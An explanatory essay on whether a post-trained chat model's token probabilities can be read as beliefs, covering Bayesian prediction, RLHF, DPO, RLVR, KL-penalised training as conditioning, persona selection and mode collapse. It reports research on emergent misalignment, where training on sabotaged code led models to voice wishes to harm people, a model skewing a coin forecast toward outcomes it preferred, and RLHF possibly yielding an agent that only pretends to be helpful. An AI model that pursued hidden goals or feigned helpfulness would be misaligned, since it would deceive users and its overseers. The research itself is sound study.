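# Whether the probabilities of a post-trained chat model can still be read as beliefs

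## What a posterior predictive is, and how a chat model is made

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it solely to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then train it further to answer questions, write replies that people rate highly, and pass checks on its work. This further training is called post-training, and it produces a chat model, the assistant that users talk to. The chat model is the same kind of network as the base model and still assigns a probability to every possible next token, but these probabilities are often very different from the base model's.

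Suppose a base model gives a certain answer to a trivia question with probability 70%. The chat model made from it gives the same answer with probability 99%, although post-training may have taught it nothing new about the question. Researchers disagree about which number, if either, is the model's credence, meaning its degree of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. One view is that the 99% is still a forecast, but now of what an approved reply would contain. Another is that it reflects a choice that training has rewarded, not a degree of belief. A third is that the belief underlies the choice and is represented somewhere inside the network.

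Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that a base model's output is a likely continuation of the text, not an attempt at a correct answer. Their example is a textbook that prints a wrong answer to explain the mistake. A base model that has learned this pattern may continue "Answer:" with a wrong option, followed by a note that it is wrong. So the 70% is primarily a forecast about text, and it can serve as a credence about the world only to the extent that the text tends to be true.

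### One coin of unknown bias

The kind of forecast that people attribute to base models has an exact definition, which a coin can illustrate. Let θ be the coin's chance of landing heads, and suppose that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. This flat distribution is the prior. Ten tosses then give 7 heads and 3 tails. A coin with bias θ would produce that exact sequence with probability θ⁷(1−θ)³, which is the likelihood of θ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that the area under it is 1. The result is the posterior, 1320·θ⁷(1−θ)³, which peaks at 0.7 and has considerable weight on either side.

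The posterior predictive forecasts the next toss by averaging the chance of heads under each possible bias, weighted by that bias's posterior probability. For the coin, this average is 8/12, or about 67%. Laplace's rule gives the same number by adding one to the heads and two to the tosses, then dividing. The forecast is slightly lower than the observed 7 in 10 because the flat prior has the same effect as having already seen one head and one tail.

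Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, write the general form:

P(next | past) = Σ P(hypothesis | past) × P(next | hypothesis, past)

with the sum running over all the hypotheses. For text, a hypothesis might concern who is writing, in what genre, on what subject and how reliably. A forecaster need not remember the whole past to apply the formula. In *What Should Embeddings Embed?* Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) work out what a perfect next-token predictor has to retain. For the coin, the counts of heads and tails are enough. Where a hidden state drives the sequence, the predictor needs the posterior over that state.

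The forecast contains less information than the posterior it is computed from. Before any toss, an observer with the flat prior gives heads a probability of 50%, and so does an observer who knows that the coin is fair. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the first observer gives heads 67%, while the second still gives it 50%. A researcher can therefore learn little about an observer's beliefs from a single probability, and much more from how that probability changes with evidence.

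### Why log loss leads to such forecasts

Base models are trained to minimize log loss, without being given a list of hypotheses or Bayes' rule. At each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.01 if that probability was 99% and 4.6 if it was 1%.

If one token follows a context 70% of the time and a single rival follows otherwise, a model that puts 70% on the common token has an average log loss of 0.61. The loss is 0.69 at 50% and 1.39 at 99%, where the model gives the rival only 1% and so takes a large loss whenever it appears. The average loss is lowest at the true 70%. The excess over that minimum, 0.78 for the model at 99%, is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a true distribution p and a forecast q, it is the sum of p·log(p/q) over the outcomes, and it is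 zero only when the two distributions agree.

An example with coins shows why the true frequencies are also posterior predictives. Suppose each run in the training data is eleven tosses of a new coin, whose bias is chosen uniformly at random. Among the runs with 7 heads in the first ten tosses, the coins' biases follow the posterior distribution, and the eleventh toss is heads in 8 out of 12 runs. A predictor that matches this frequency therefore matches the posterior predictive, whether or not anything inside it resembles a calculation with hypotheses. Ortega and colleagues describe the training samples as already filtered according to Bayes' rule.

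Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* that a predictor's expected excess log loss equals its KL divergence from the Bayesian mixture, so only the Bayesian predictor reaches zero. A network matches that predictor if it is flexible enough and is trained to convergence. They warn that the largest models may fail to meet both conditions, and may receive inputs unlike anything in their training.

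Their coin experiments also compare two ways of adapting a trained predictor, prompting and retraining. A prompt supplies more evidence but doesn't change the network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers. The team trained small networks on coins with every bias equally likely, then tried to adapt them to a narrower task in which the bias was either 0.2 or 0.8. Retraining all the weights produced optimal forecasts, but no prompt did, not even strings of specially tuned input vectors. The theory predicts this failure, because updating a flat prior on coin tosses gives a posterior with one peak, and the new task requires two. Post-training, like retraining in these experiments, changes the weights.

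### From base model to assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a book-length survey, describes the stages of post-training in order. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with example replies, about ten thousand for OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 and about a million for Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024. They then continue training with the same log loss as before, counted only over the tokens of the reply. The argument about log loss still applies because the model is still rewarded for placing probability on what the example's writer wrote, but the target is now replies that fulfil a request instead of text at large.

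Developers next train a reward model, a second network that scores each reply. Raters compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the chance that reply A beats reply B depend only on the difference between their scores, through σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)). Equal scores give A an even chance, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Developers fit the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This again minimizes log loss, so the reward model is also trained to forecast, in this case which reply raters will pick.

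Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the chat model to earn higher scores. The model writes a reply, the reward model scores the whole of it, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely. In this setting the model is a policy: a rule that gives the probability of each possible output, judged by the reward it earns. Since the reward model only approximates what people want, developers hold the policy back with a penalty, and the quantity to maximise becomes

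expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

Reinforcement learning starts from the reference model, and β sets how strongly the KL penalty keeps the policy close to it. The optimal policy is found by multiplying each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a KL penalty on every token, measured from the SFT model. The version named InstructGPT also included some ordinary pretraining loss in its training objective.

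The KL divergence in this penalty runs in the opposite direction from the one in log loss, so the two treat a move from 70% to 99% differently. Log loss averages over what the text actually contains, and forecasting 99% where 70% is right raises it by 0.78. The penalty averages over what the policy itself produces. With one rival answer, moving from the reference model's 70% to 99% incurs a penalty of 0.31β. Dropping the rival altogether raises the penalty to only 0.36β, whereas log loss would become infinite. When β is small, a modest gain in reward outweighs the penalty.

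Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective but trains directly on the rated pairs, without a separate reward model. For each reply in a pair, it measures how far the model has raised or lowered that reply's probability relative to the reference model. It trains the model only to widen the gap between these two changes in favour of the preferred reply. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities tend to fall, with the rejected reply's falling further, and that some of the lost probability may go to replies that nobody rated.

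Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A mathematical answer that matches the known solution or a program that passes its tests gets a reward of 1, and a failure usually gets 0. Training samples several answers to each problem, shifts probability towards those that pass, and may return to the same problems hundreds of times. In the basic scheme, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation that reaches the same answer. Many recipes for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, including Magistral and Skywork OR-1, drop the KL penalty entirely.

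Tülu 3 went through SFT, preference training and RLVR once each. DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model that made RLVR widely known, was fine-tuned on sample reasoning, trained for a long run with RLVR, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 filtered samples, and then given a last round of reinforcement learning with both kinds of reward. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialists (nine for Kimi K3) and merging them by on-policy distillation. In this method, a student model generates text and is trained on its teachers' probabilities for that text. A current assistant may therefore have no single reward and no single reference model behind it.

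### Calibration, and what "the model's probability" refers to

One way to judge whether a model's forecasts count as beliefs is to check their calibration, or how well they agree with the facts over many questions. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% probability are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. For example, if a model answers 600 questions at 99% confidence and gets 80% right, and answers another 400 at 70% confidence and gets 70% right, the gaps are 0.19 and 0, and the error is 0.114. Some researchers use a variant that smooths over confidence levels instead of binning them.

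A model can have a low calibration error without having much knowledge. For example, a model that gives 60% to every answer and is right six times in ten is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) connects calibration to log loss. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it gives its top answer a probability of 70%, a simple correction that lowers that probability in those cases would reduce the loss. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind helps, and they argue that pretraining is unlikely to miss such simple improvements. The argument also applies to SFT. It gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, but it doesn't rule it out.

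People use the phrase "the model's probability" for three different quantities. The most direct is the token probability, which the network outputs at every step. It works well as a measure of confidence on a multiple-choice question, where the whole answer is one letter. On an open question, it also depends on wording. Asked for the capital of France, a model may split its first-token probability between "Paris", "It's" and "The" even though it would go on to answer Paris in every case, so the probability of "Paris" understates its confidence. Written reasoning can make the token probability too high instead. Once a model has written out a derivation that ends in 12, the token "12" in its closing line gets a probability near 1, however uncertain that result was at the start.

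The answer share avoids both problems. Nakkiran and colleagues draw 50 replies to each question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They group replies that mean the same thing and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. The 70% and 99% in the trivia example are best read as answer shares.

Verbalised confidence is the probability that a model writes in words, such as "I am about 80% sure". The tokens in that sentence have their own probabilities, which post-training shaped just as it shaped those of the answers. The stated probability need not match the answer share. A chat model can give the same answer in 99 out of 100 replies and still write "80%" when a user asks how sure it is.

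## The view that post-training is Bayesian conditioning

On one view of which number is the credence, the chat model's 99% is the same kind of number as the base model's 70%. Both are forecasts of text, but the 99% is also conditioned on the reply earning a high reward. Post-training would then supply evidence that the model updates on.

The mathematical case for this view comes from *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022). Without a KL penalty, training maximises expected reward alone, so if one reply scores higher than all others, the optimal policy gives that reply every time. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Researchers had already seen milder forms of this collapse in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation, where models trained for reward alone became repetitive and less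 fluent. Korbak and colleagues attribute the problem to treating a language model as a policy that should pick the best action, when it started out as a generative model that should reproduce a whole range of text.

### How the penalty turns a reward into evidence

Take a single prompt. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the reference model gives to reply x, π(x) the probability that the policy in training gives it, and r(x) its reward. In these symbols, the KL-penalised objective is

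J(π) = Σ π(x)·r(x) − β·Σ π(x)·log[π(x)/π₀(x)]

with both sums running over every possible reply. Since r(x) is the same as β·log exp(r(x)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β·Σ π(x)·log[π(x) / (π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β))]

The product π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not sum to 1 over the replies. Call its sum Z, and divide by it:

π*(x) = π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z

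Putting Z·π*(x) in place of the product gives

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. So π* is the optimal policy, and any change that improves the objective reduces the policy's divergence from π* by the size of the improvement divided by β.

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) takes the place of the likelihood, and Z normalizes the result. Defenders of this view therefore call π* a posterior, and the name "conditioned distribution" suits it for the same reason. In the trivia example, suppose the reference model gives one answer 70% and the only other answer 30%. If the first answer's reward is higher by 3.75β, its odds grow by a factor of about 42.5, from 70:30 to about 99:1.

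Statisticians often face a posterior they can write down but can't compute. Here, computing Z would mean adding up a term for every reply the model could write. Variational inference avoids this computation by searching a manageable family of distributions for the member with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. For a chat model, the family consists of every distribution the network can produce under some setting of its weights, and reinforcement learning is the search. The family may not contain π* itself, so even perfect training might only approximate it.

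Korbak and colleagues also argue that this description explains why the method works. Reward maximisation degenerates without the divergence term. Generative distributional control, a method that fits a model to a target distribution and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of KL-penalised training. They conclude that the method works because it minimises the divergence, and that "reinforcement learning" is only one way to describe that minimisation.

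### When the update is literal conditioning

The analogy with Bayes' rule is exact when the trainer's requirement is a yes/no filter. Suppose a dialogue system must never use a curse word but may otherwise behave as before. Let b(x) be 1 if reply x contains no curses and 0 otherwise. The target is then π₀(x)·b(x)/Z, where π₀ is the reference model and Z is its probability of producing a clean reply. This is, by definition, the reference model's probability of x given that the reply is clean. A person could sample from this distribution without training by drawing replies from the reference model and discarding any that contain curses.

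Graded rewards fit the same pattern. Korbak and colleagues require rewards to be zero or negative, so that exp(r(x)/β) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability of acceptance. If r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that a reply is inoffensive and β is 1, each reply drawn from the reference model is accepted with that probability, and the accepted replies follow π*. Any reward with an upper limit can take this form, because subtracting the limit from every score changes Z but not π*. Every such π* is therefore the reference distribution conditioned on the reply being accepted.

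When β is small, the 0 or 1 reward of RLVR acts almost like a filter that removes incorrect solutions. If the reference model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, the optimal policy π* solves it in 40% when β is 1 and in more than 99.9% when β is 0.1. As β approaches zero, π* approaches the reference model's distribution over correct solutions. When β is exactly zero, that distribution is not the only optimum, because a policy that always gives the same correct solution scores just as well.

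### The odds between replies and the next token

Dividing π* for one reply by π* for another removes Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

If two replies have equal reward, the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model, whatever the value of β. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the reference model writes "It's Canberra" with probability 42%, "Canberra" with 28% and "Sydney" with 30%. If both correct replies have a reward of 1, the wrong one has a reward of 0 and β is 0.25, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 59.5%, 39.7% and 0.8%. The two correct replies are still in the ratio 3 to 2.

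This property is the best reason to think a credence could survive post-training. Suppose a user asks which of two teams will win tomorrow, and the reward depends only on how clearly the reply is written. If the reference model names the home team in 60% of its replies, and replies naming either team are rewarded equally, then the optimal chat model also names the home team in 60%. Anyone who read that number as a credence before post-training has the same grounds for doing so afterwards. Researchers can also check whether a chat model preserves these odds. If it settles on one of several equally rewarded replies, it has departed from the optimum.

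The same formula determines the probability of each token. Keep the prompt fixed, and let s be the reply so far. Define V(s) as the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the reply, each weighted by its probability. Summing π* over every reply that begins with s gives π₀(s)·V(s)/Z. The probability of the next token t is the sum for replies that begin with s and then t, divided by the sum for replies that begin with s. Again Z cancels:

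π*(t | s) = π₀(t | s) × V(s, t)/V(s)

With a filter, V is the reference model's chance of finishing with a reply that passes. Suppose this chance is 30% at some point in a solution. The reference model gives one possible next token a probability of 20%, and after that token the chance of passing would be 90%. The optimal policy gives the token a probability of 0.2 × 0.9/0.3, or 60%. The other tokens lead to a pass only 15% of the time on average, and their combined probability falls from 80% to 40%. Where the choice of token makes no difference to V, the chat model's probabilities equal the reference model's.

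The optimal chat model still forecasts the next token, and its forecasts are fully Bayesian if the reference model's were. But the text it forecasts is the reference model's text after selection for reward. If it gives an answer a probability of 99%, that answer makes up 99% of the selected replies.

### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

A theorem about the optimum doesn't show what kind of system training actually produces. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) offers a hypothesis about this. It treats a pretrained model as a predictive model of the world, as observed through the text or images that reach its training data. A prompt conditions the model on a particular piece of text. A reward can impose a less direct condition, such as that the text meets certain criteria. The "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" holds that the result of RLHF is well described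 as a predictive model under some such condition, and not as, for example, an agent that pursues reward. The paper calls the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain".

The KL penalty sets the size of the update. A strong penalty keeps the update modest, while having no penalty makes it infinite, as if the evidence were certain. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if the theorem held in practice, an adequate penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true. They also cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which larger models reached higher true reward after RLHF mainly because they started from a higher level. This is consistent with scale improving the prior, although they concede that other accounts of RLHF might predict the same result.

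They describe two ways in which the hypothesis could fail. First, a base model has to predict people who plan and pursue goals, so it presumably contains some machinery for working out what a goal-directed person would do. RLHF might keep that machinery, discard the rest of the simulation and use the machinery to choose the model's own outputs. Second, RLHF must store the condition in the weights, whereas a prompt supplies it as input. A full description of the intended helpful assistant might take up more of the network than a simple goal combined with the ability to work out what earns reward. If training favours simple solutions regardless of where it starts, it could then produce an agent that pursues the simple goal.

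Hubinger and colleagues think the conditioning hypothesis is considerably more likely to hold if the outcome of RLHF depends on the model it starts from, because that model is a predictor. Mixing ordinary pretraining into RLHF, as InstructGPT's training did, would help by forcing the model to remain able to predict text in general.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it may be unclear from the reward which condition the model has learned. A reward of 1 whenever an image contains a cat corresponds to a clear condition. A reward for images that raters find beautiful could correspond to a more beautiful world, to the tastes of particular raters, or to a person trying to please them. Training for helpfulness could likewise yield the condition "this is a very helpful AI" or "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". These conditions may produce the same replies in training but quite different ones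 elsewhere. To reduce the ambiguity, Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people for the probability that an output has some definite property and using its logarithm as the reward. At a β of 1, this is the same acceptance rule used earlier for inoffensive replies.

### One scheme for prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Chat models also go through SFT, and users adapt them further with examples in the prompt. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) treats all these steps as successive rounds of conditioning, in which "today's posterior" becomes "tomorrow's prior". This holds mathematically for two rounds of KL-penalised training, provided the second round uses the first round's optimum as its reference model. The factors exp(r₁/β₁) and exp(r₂/β₂) then multiply, so the order of the rounds doesn't matter, as with independent pieces of evidence in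 Bayes' rule.

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, works out a more detailed version. In-context learning (ICL) is a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The ideal forecast is again a posterior predictive, where the hypotheses are the tasks that might have produced the examples. Fan describes SFT as fitting the network to a distribution of this kind by imitation, and KL-penalised training as fitting it to π*. Each method defines a target from a prior and some signal of quality, then fits the network to that target as closely as it can.

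Reward-weighted SFT, one method in the scheme, makes the forecasting interpretation unusually concrete. Developers sample replies from the reference model, weight each one by exp(r/β), and train on them with ordinary log loss. Fan proves that minimizing this loss gives the closest approximation to π*, as measured by KL(π* ‖ π). The argument that log loss leads to true frequencies therefore still applies, but the frequencies are those of the reweighted text.

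Reinforcement learning minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(π ‖ π*), as the derivation above shows. Fan treats standard algorithms as approximately minimising KL(π* ‖ π) too, which the mathematics doesn't strictly justify. Minimising either divergence yields π* if the network can represent it and training succeeds. If the network can't represent π*, reinforcement learning may give zero probability to some outputs that π* can produce, which would make the log loss infinite.

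Fan also gives a step-by-step version for reasoning and other long tasks. It multiplies each token's probability by exp(Q/β), where Q is an estimate of the average reward that will follow. The token form above instead exponentiates each possible reward before averaging. If a token leads to a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.1, the step-by-step factor is about 148 and the token form's factor is about 11,000. The step-by-step version is therefore an approximation to conditioning on the finished reply, and can sometimes be inaccurate.

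The scheme's experiments use small models from Qwen3, Alibaba's open model family. When the sampled replies stayed close to the reference model, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, changed the weights in practically the same direction (a cosine similarity of 1.000). When the replies did not stay close, the similarity dropped to between 0.11 and 0.36. Reward-weighted SFT moved the weights in a largely different direction from GRPO even when the replies stayed close, with a similarity of at most 0.2. On 256 mathematics problems, a reward-weighted method solved 106, plain SFT 100 and GRPO 97, differences too small to separate the methods.

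These results are weak evidence that trained models are Bayesian. PPO and GRPO share a reward signal, so we would expect them to agree whether or not the models are Bayesian, and no experiment compares a trained model's probabilities with π*. Fan claims only that the methods are equivalent in their targets and the general form of their updates. Within those limits, the scheme shows that reinforcement learning can have the same kind of target as imitation.

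### The character as the hidden variable

The posterior predictive in the coin example averages over hidden explanations, and π* by itself doesn't say what they are for a chat model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that the most important one is the character who is speaking. Marks, Lindsey and Olah work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They hold that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training refines its picture of one of them, the Assistant. In the notation of the coin example, this amounts to

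P(next | text) = Σ P(character | text, training episodes) × P(next | character, text)

Each training episode pairs an input with an approved output, and counts as evidence about what sort of character would respond to that input in that way. This explains some otherwise puzzling results. Researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code, and the models then expressed wishes to harm people in unrelated conversations. If a person who quietly sabotages code is more likely than others to be malicious, the episodes raise the probability of a malicious Assistant. In another experiment, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to say that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century.

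A variation on the code experiment supports the Bayesian interpretation more directly. When the training prompts ask for insecure code, training on the same outputs no longer produces broad misbehaviour. Suppose that a malicious programmer would insert a flaw unasked in half of all cases, and a helpful one in 1 case in 100. An unrequested flaw then favours malice by 50 to 1. Both programmers would supply a flaw the user asked for, so a requested flaw favours neither. We would not expect this difference if training simply strengthened whatever the model outputs.

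The conditioning in this model differs slightly from the conditioning in the theorem. Suppose a base model assigns 40% probability to the speaker being an expert, who would be right 90% of the time, and 60% to a careless writer, who would be right 30% of the time. The base model then gives the right answer 54% of the time. Selecting each reply for correctness raises this to 100%, because the check supplies the answer. Learning that the speaker is the expert raises it only to 90%, because experts make mistakes. The 90% can more plausibly be read as uncertainty about the question, because it is a forecast of a fallible person's answer, whereas the 100% results from filtering replies.

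The persona selection model also changes whose beliefs are at issue. Marks and colleagues consider it risky to attribute beliefs to the underlying language model but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in a novel. In their example, a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know this is false and want the character to be wrong, or may not know that it is false. Similarly, a 99% probability for an answer is the model's prediction of what the Assistant will say, and the underlying model may or may not represent that answer as true.

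The strictest version of this view is that fine-tuning is Bayesian conditioning, in which training episodes raise the weight of the hypotheses that predicted them and the tuned model keeps predicting text from the revised mixture. Marks and colleagues find this "somewhat too strong" for the evidence, though some of their observations support it. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the words as part of a data file, much as a base model might.

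They report a coin-flip test as evidence against this view. A user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they will give it a dice problem if a coin lands heads and ask for help poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The text stops just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and with the sides swapped, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. The base model typically stayed near 50%.

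A forecaster that had only learned more about the Assistant's character would have no reason to change its forecast of a fair coin. Marks and colleagues suggest that the tilt toward heads may arise because the Assistant's traits leak into text the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing, or because the model has learned to predict situations that turn out as the Assistant would prefer. The token form would produce the same tilt if the user's words were also selected for reward, because heads leads to better-scoring text and so has a higher V. Post-training doesn't normally score the user's words, so the theorem doesn't predict the result, but it does show how an accurate forecast of selected text can be a bad credence about a coin.

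### A likelihood that the trainer chooses, one prompt at a time

In the coin example, the likelihood comes from a claim about how the tosses arose. The factor exp(r/β) rests on no such claim. Fan calls it a pseudo-likelihood, and the trainer chooses both of its ingredients. Suppose that the reward model scores the favoured trivia answer 0.375 higher than its rival, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means that raters prefer it 59% of the time. With β at 1, the optimal policy moves from 70% to 77%. With β at 0.1 it moves to 99%, as though ten independent comparisons had all come out at the same odds. The raters' judgements are the same in both cases. (What a reward is evidence of, if anything, is a further dispute.)

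If the reward can be chosen freely, a policy π counts as a posterior whenever it gives some probability to every reply that the reference model π₀ might produce, and to no others. Setting r(x) to β·log[π(x)/π₀(x)] makes π exactly the conditioned distribution. Real evidence is more restrictive. In the coin experiments of Genewein and colleagues, no series of tosses could produce the two-peaked posterior that a suitable reward could produce at once. Calling a chat model a posterior therefore says almost nothing about it unless the reward is specified in advance, as it is when the claim is about the reward used in training.

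Korbak concedes that the objective does not explicitly encourage a model to give uncertainty estimates that match how often it is wrong. The reward is computed for one reply at a time, and Korbak suggests that progress on this might require feedback on a whole distribution of replies.

The other gap is that the theorem yields a separate posterior for each prompt and does not require these posteriors to be consistent as beliefs about a single world. Each prompt has its own Z, so adding a constant to the score of every reply to one prompt does not change the optimum. Suppose the reference model answers "yes" to a question with probability 70% and "yes" to the opposite question with probability 30%. If the reward for "yes" is higher by 2β in both cases, the optimal policy answers "yes" to the first question 94.5% of the time and to its opposite 76% of the time. Both figures follow from the formula,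 but as credences in a claim and its negation they add up to about 170%.

Log loss doesn't guarantee this kind of coherence either. A base model has to get it from the text, where writers who answer both questions truthfully will produce frequencies that add up to 100%. Reweighting each prompt separately can destroy that agreement. Fan uses a related point to explain why worked examples in a prompt sometimes make DeepSeek R1 perform worse. In Fan's account, reinforcement learning fitted the model to a target for prompts without examples, but not to the different target that the examples define.

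A stable character could restore some of the coherence, since an honest Assistant who affirmed a claim would also deny its opposite. That stability would have to come from how the network generalises across prompts, because the KL-penalised objective neither rewards nor penalises it.

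## The view that a chat model's probabilities are choices, not beliefs

A rival to the conditioning view treats reward as a payoff rather than as evidence. On this view, training teaches the model which reply to give, and how often the model gives that reply need not match how likely anything is. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, the pseudonymous researcher janus (2022) raised this doubt about text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that gave almost the same reply to some questions every time: "does it even still make sense to think of its outputs as 'probabilities'?" The best argument that it doesn't make sense comes from elementary decision theory.

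### Calling the coin

After 7 heads in 10 tosses of a coin of unknown bias, the posterior predictive gives heads 8/12, or 67%. Suppose a model with exactly that credence has to call the next toss, and gets a reward of 1 for a correct call and 0 for a wrong one. If it calls heads with probability q, its expected reward is

q × 2/3 + (1 − q) × 1/3 = 1/3 + q/3

This rises all the way to q = 1. Log loss, which scores q as a forecast of the toss, favours a different value:

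| Probability of "heads" | Expected reward | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 67% | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.67 | infinite |

The best forecaster outputs 67% and the best caller outputs 100%, though both have the same credence. The caller's output shows only that its credence in heads is above one half, since a model with a credence of 51% or 99% would also call heads every time.

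### Why mixing loses reward

The same holds for any set of replies. Fix a prompt, and let R(x) be the expected reward of reply x, averaged over everything the model can't know when it answers. Let M be the highest of these values. A policy π earns Σ π(x)·R(x) on average, so it falls short of the maximum by

M − Σ π(x)·R(x) = Σ π(x)·(M − R(x))

No term on the right is negative, and each reply worse than the best adds its probability times its shortfall. Without an anchor, a policy that mixes replies of unequal expected reward therefore always earns less than one that gives only the best reply. A caller who says "heads" 67% of the time loses 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.11, which is the difference between 0.67 and 0.56 in the table. Korbak and colleagues consider this collapse onto the best reply unavoidable when reward is the only objective.

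Training pushes in this direction even when the model starts out calibrated. The gradient of expected reward raises or lowers a reply's score (the number the network converts into a probability) in proportion to π(x) times the difference between R(x) and the policy's average reward. When the model's probability of "heads" matches the true frequency of 67%, "heads" still earns 0.11 more than the average, so the update raises its probability further. The gradient of log loss is proportional to the gap between the model's probability and the true frequency, which is zero here.

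A base model is also a policy in the minimal sense that it assigns probabilities to possible outputs. Its probabilities can be read as forecasts because they were trained with log loss. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual credence. A reward for the sampled reply is not a proper scoring rule for the probabilities the model sampled it from.

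Concentrated output alone doesn't prove that a model has become a policy of this kind. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) drew 100 continuations of each of 80 short prompts and found that those from RLHF models were highly similar to one another, unlike those from base models. *Predicting vs. Acting*, their paper, describes a trade-off between acting and predicting, and suggests it may persist as alignment techniques improve. But a conditioned distribution with a small β would be concentrated too. And janus, who had blamed RLHF for the behaviour of text-davinci-002, later learned that OpenAI had not trained that model with RLHF.

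### "Probably" every time

In a comment under *Mysteries of mode collapse*, Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, explained why developers would often want concentrated output. Suppose a user asks whether a claim is true and the model gives it an 80% probability. A base model might answer "Yes" in 80% of samples and "No" in the rest. Christiano wrote that the intended behaviour is to answer "Probably" in all of them. A user who sees only one reply learns about the uncertainty from "Probably" but is misled by a random "No".

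On this view, a chat model's uncertainty can appear in the content of its reply instead of in the probabilities of different replies, depending on the reward. Suppose "Yes" earns 1 if the claim is true and loses 2 if it is false, while "Probably" earns 0.7 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, and the rewards for "No" and "Probably not" mirror these. At a credence of 80%, "Yes" has an expected reward of 0.4 and "Probably" has 0.56, so the best policy always answers "Probably". It does the same at any credence between 50% and about 87%, switching to "Yes" above that range and "Probably not" just below it. The word "Probably" therefore shows that the credence is in this range, but its probability is 1 throughout and gives no further information.

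If "Yes" earned 1 when true and 0 when false, its expected reward would be 0.8, and the best policy would never hedge. The uncertainty would then disappear from both the distribution and the wording of the answer.

Christiano expected something similar, but because he thought the model of the time was not competent enough to answer "Probably" consistently and would answer "Yes" every time. He said users could read confidence from the token probabilities instead, but only with the purely generative model. He also listed cases where low variety hurts users, such as when they choose a favourite among several completions or take a majority vote over several chains of reasoning.

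### What a token probability would then measure

If this view is right, a researcher who reads a chat model's token probabilities as credences mistakes a decision rule for a forecast. Suppose a caller knows that a coin lands heads 67% of the time and therefore always answers "heads". A calibration test that treated the share of "heads" answers as the caller's confidence would show a gap of 33 percentage points and suggest severe overconfidence, even though the caller knows the exact odds. Rescaling the 100% to 67% would correct the score for this coin, but the caller also answers "heads" 100% of the time for coins with other odds, so no rescaling of that number alone can distinguish between them.

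A probability in the middle of the range needn't be a credence either. It may reflect only a choice between wordings, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", or the fact that training stopped early.

The argument from optimal choice also doesn't determine what a policy will do when answers tie. Suppose a user asks for a random integer from 0 to 100, and every integer earns the same reward. A policy that spreads its answers evenly then earns as much as one that always answers 97, so the proof gives no reason to prefer either. Christiano pointed out that an RLHF reward depends only on the prompt and a single completion, so it can't depend on the distribution of outputs, although what people want sometimes does. He expected training to reach a reasonable random strategy eventually, but perhaps only with orders of magnitude more ratings. In practice a reward model will seldom give two replies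 exactly the same score, and without an anchor even a slight difference makes one number the best answer.

### Where reinforcement learning as inference breaks down

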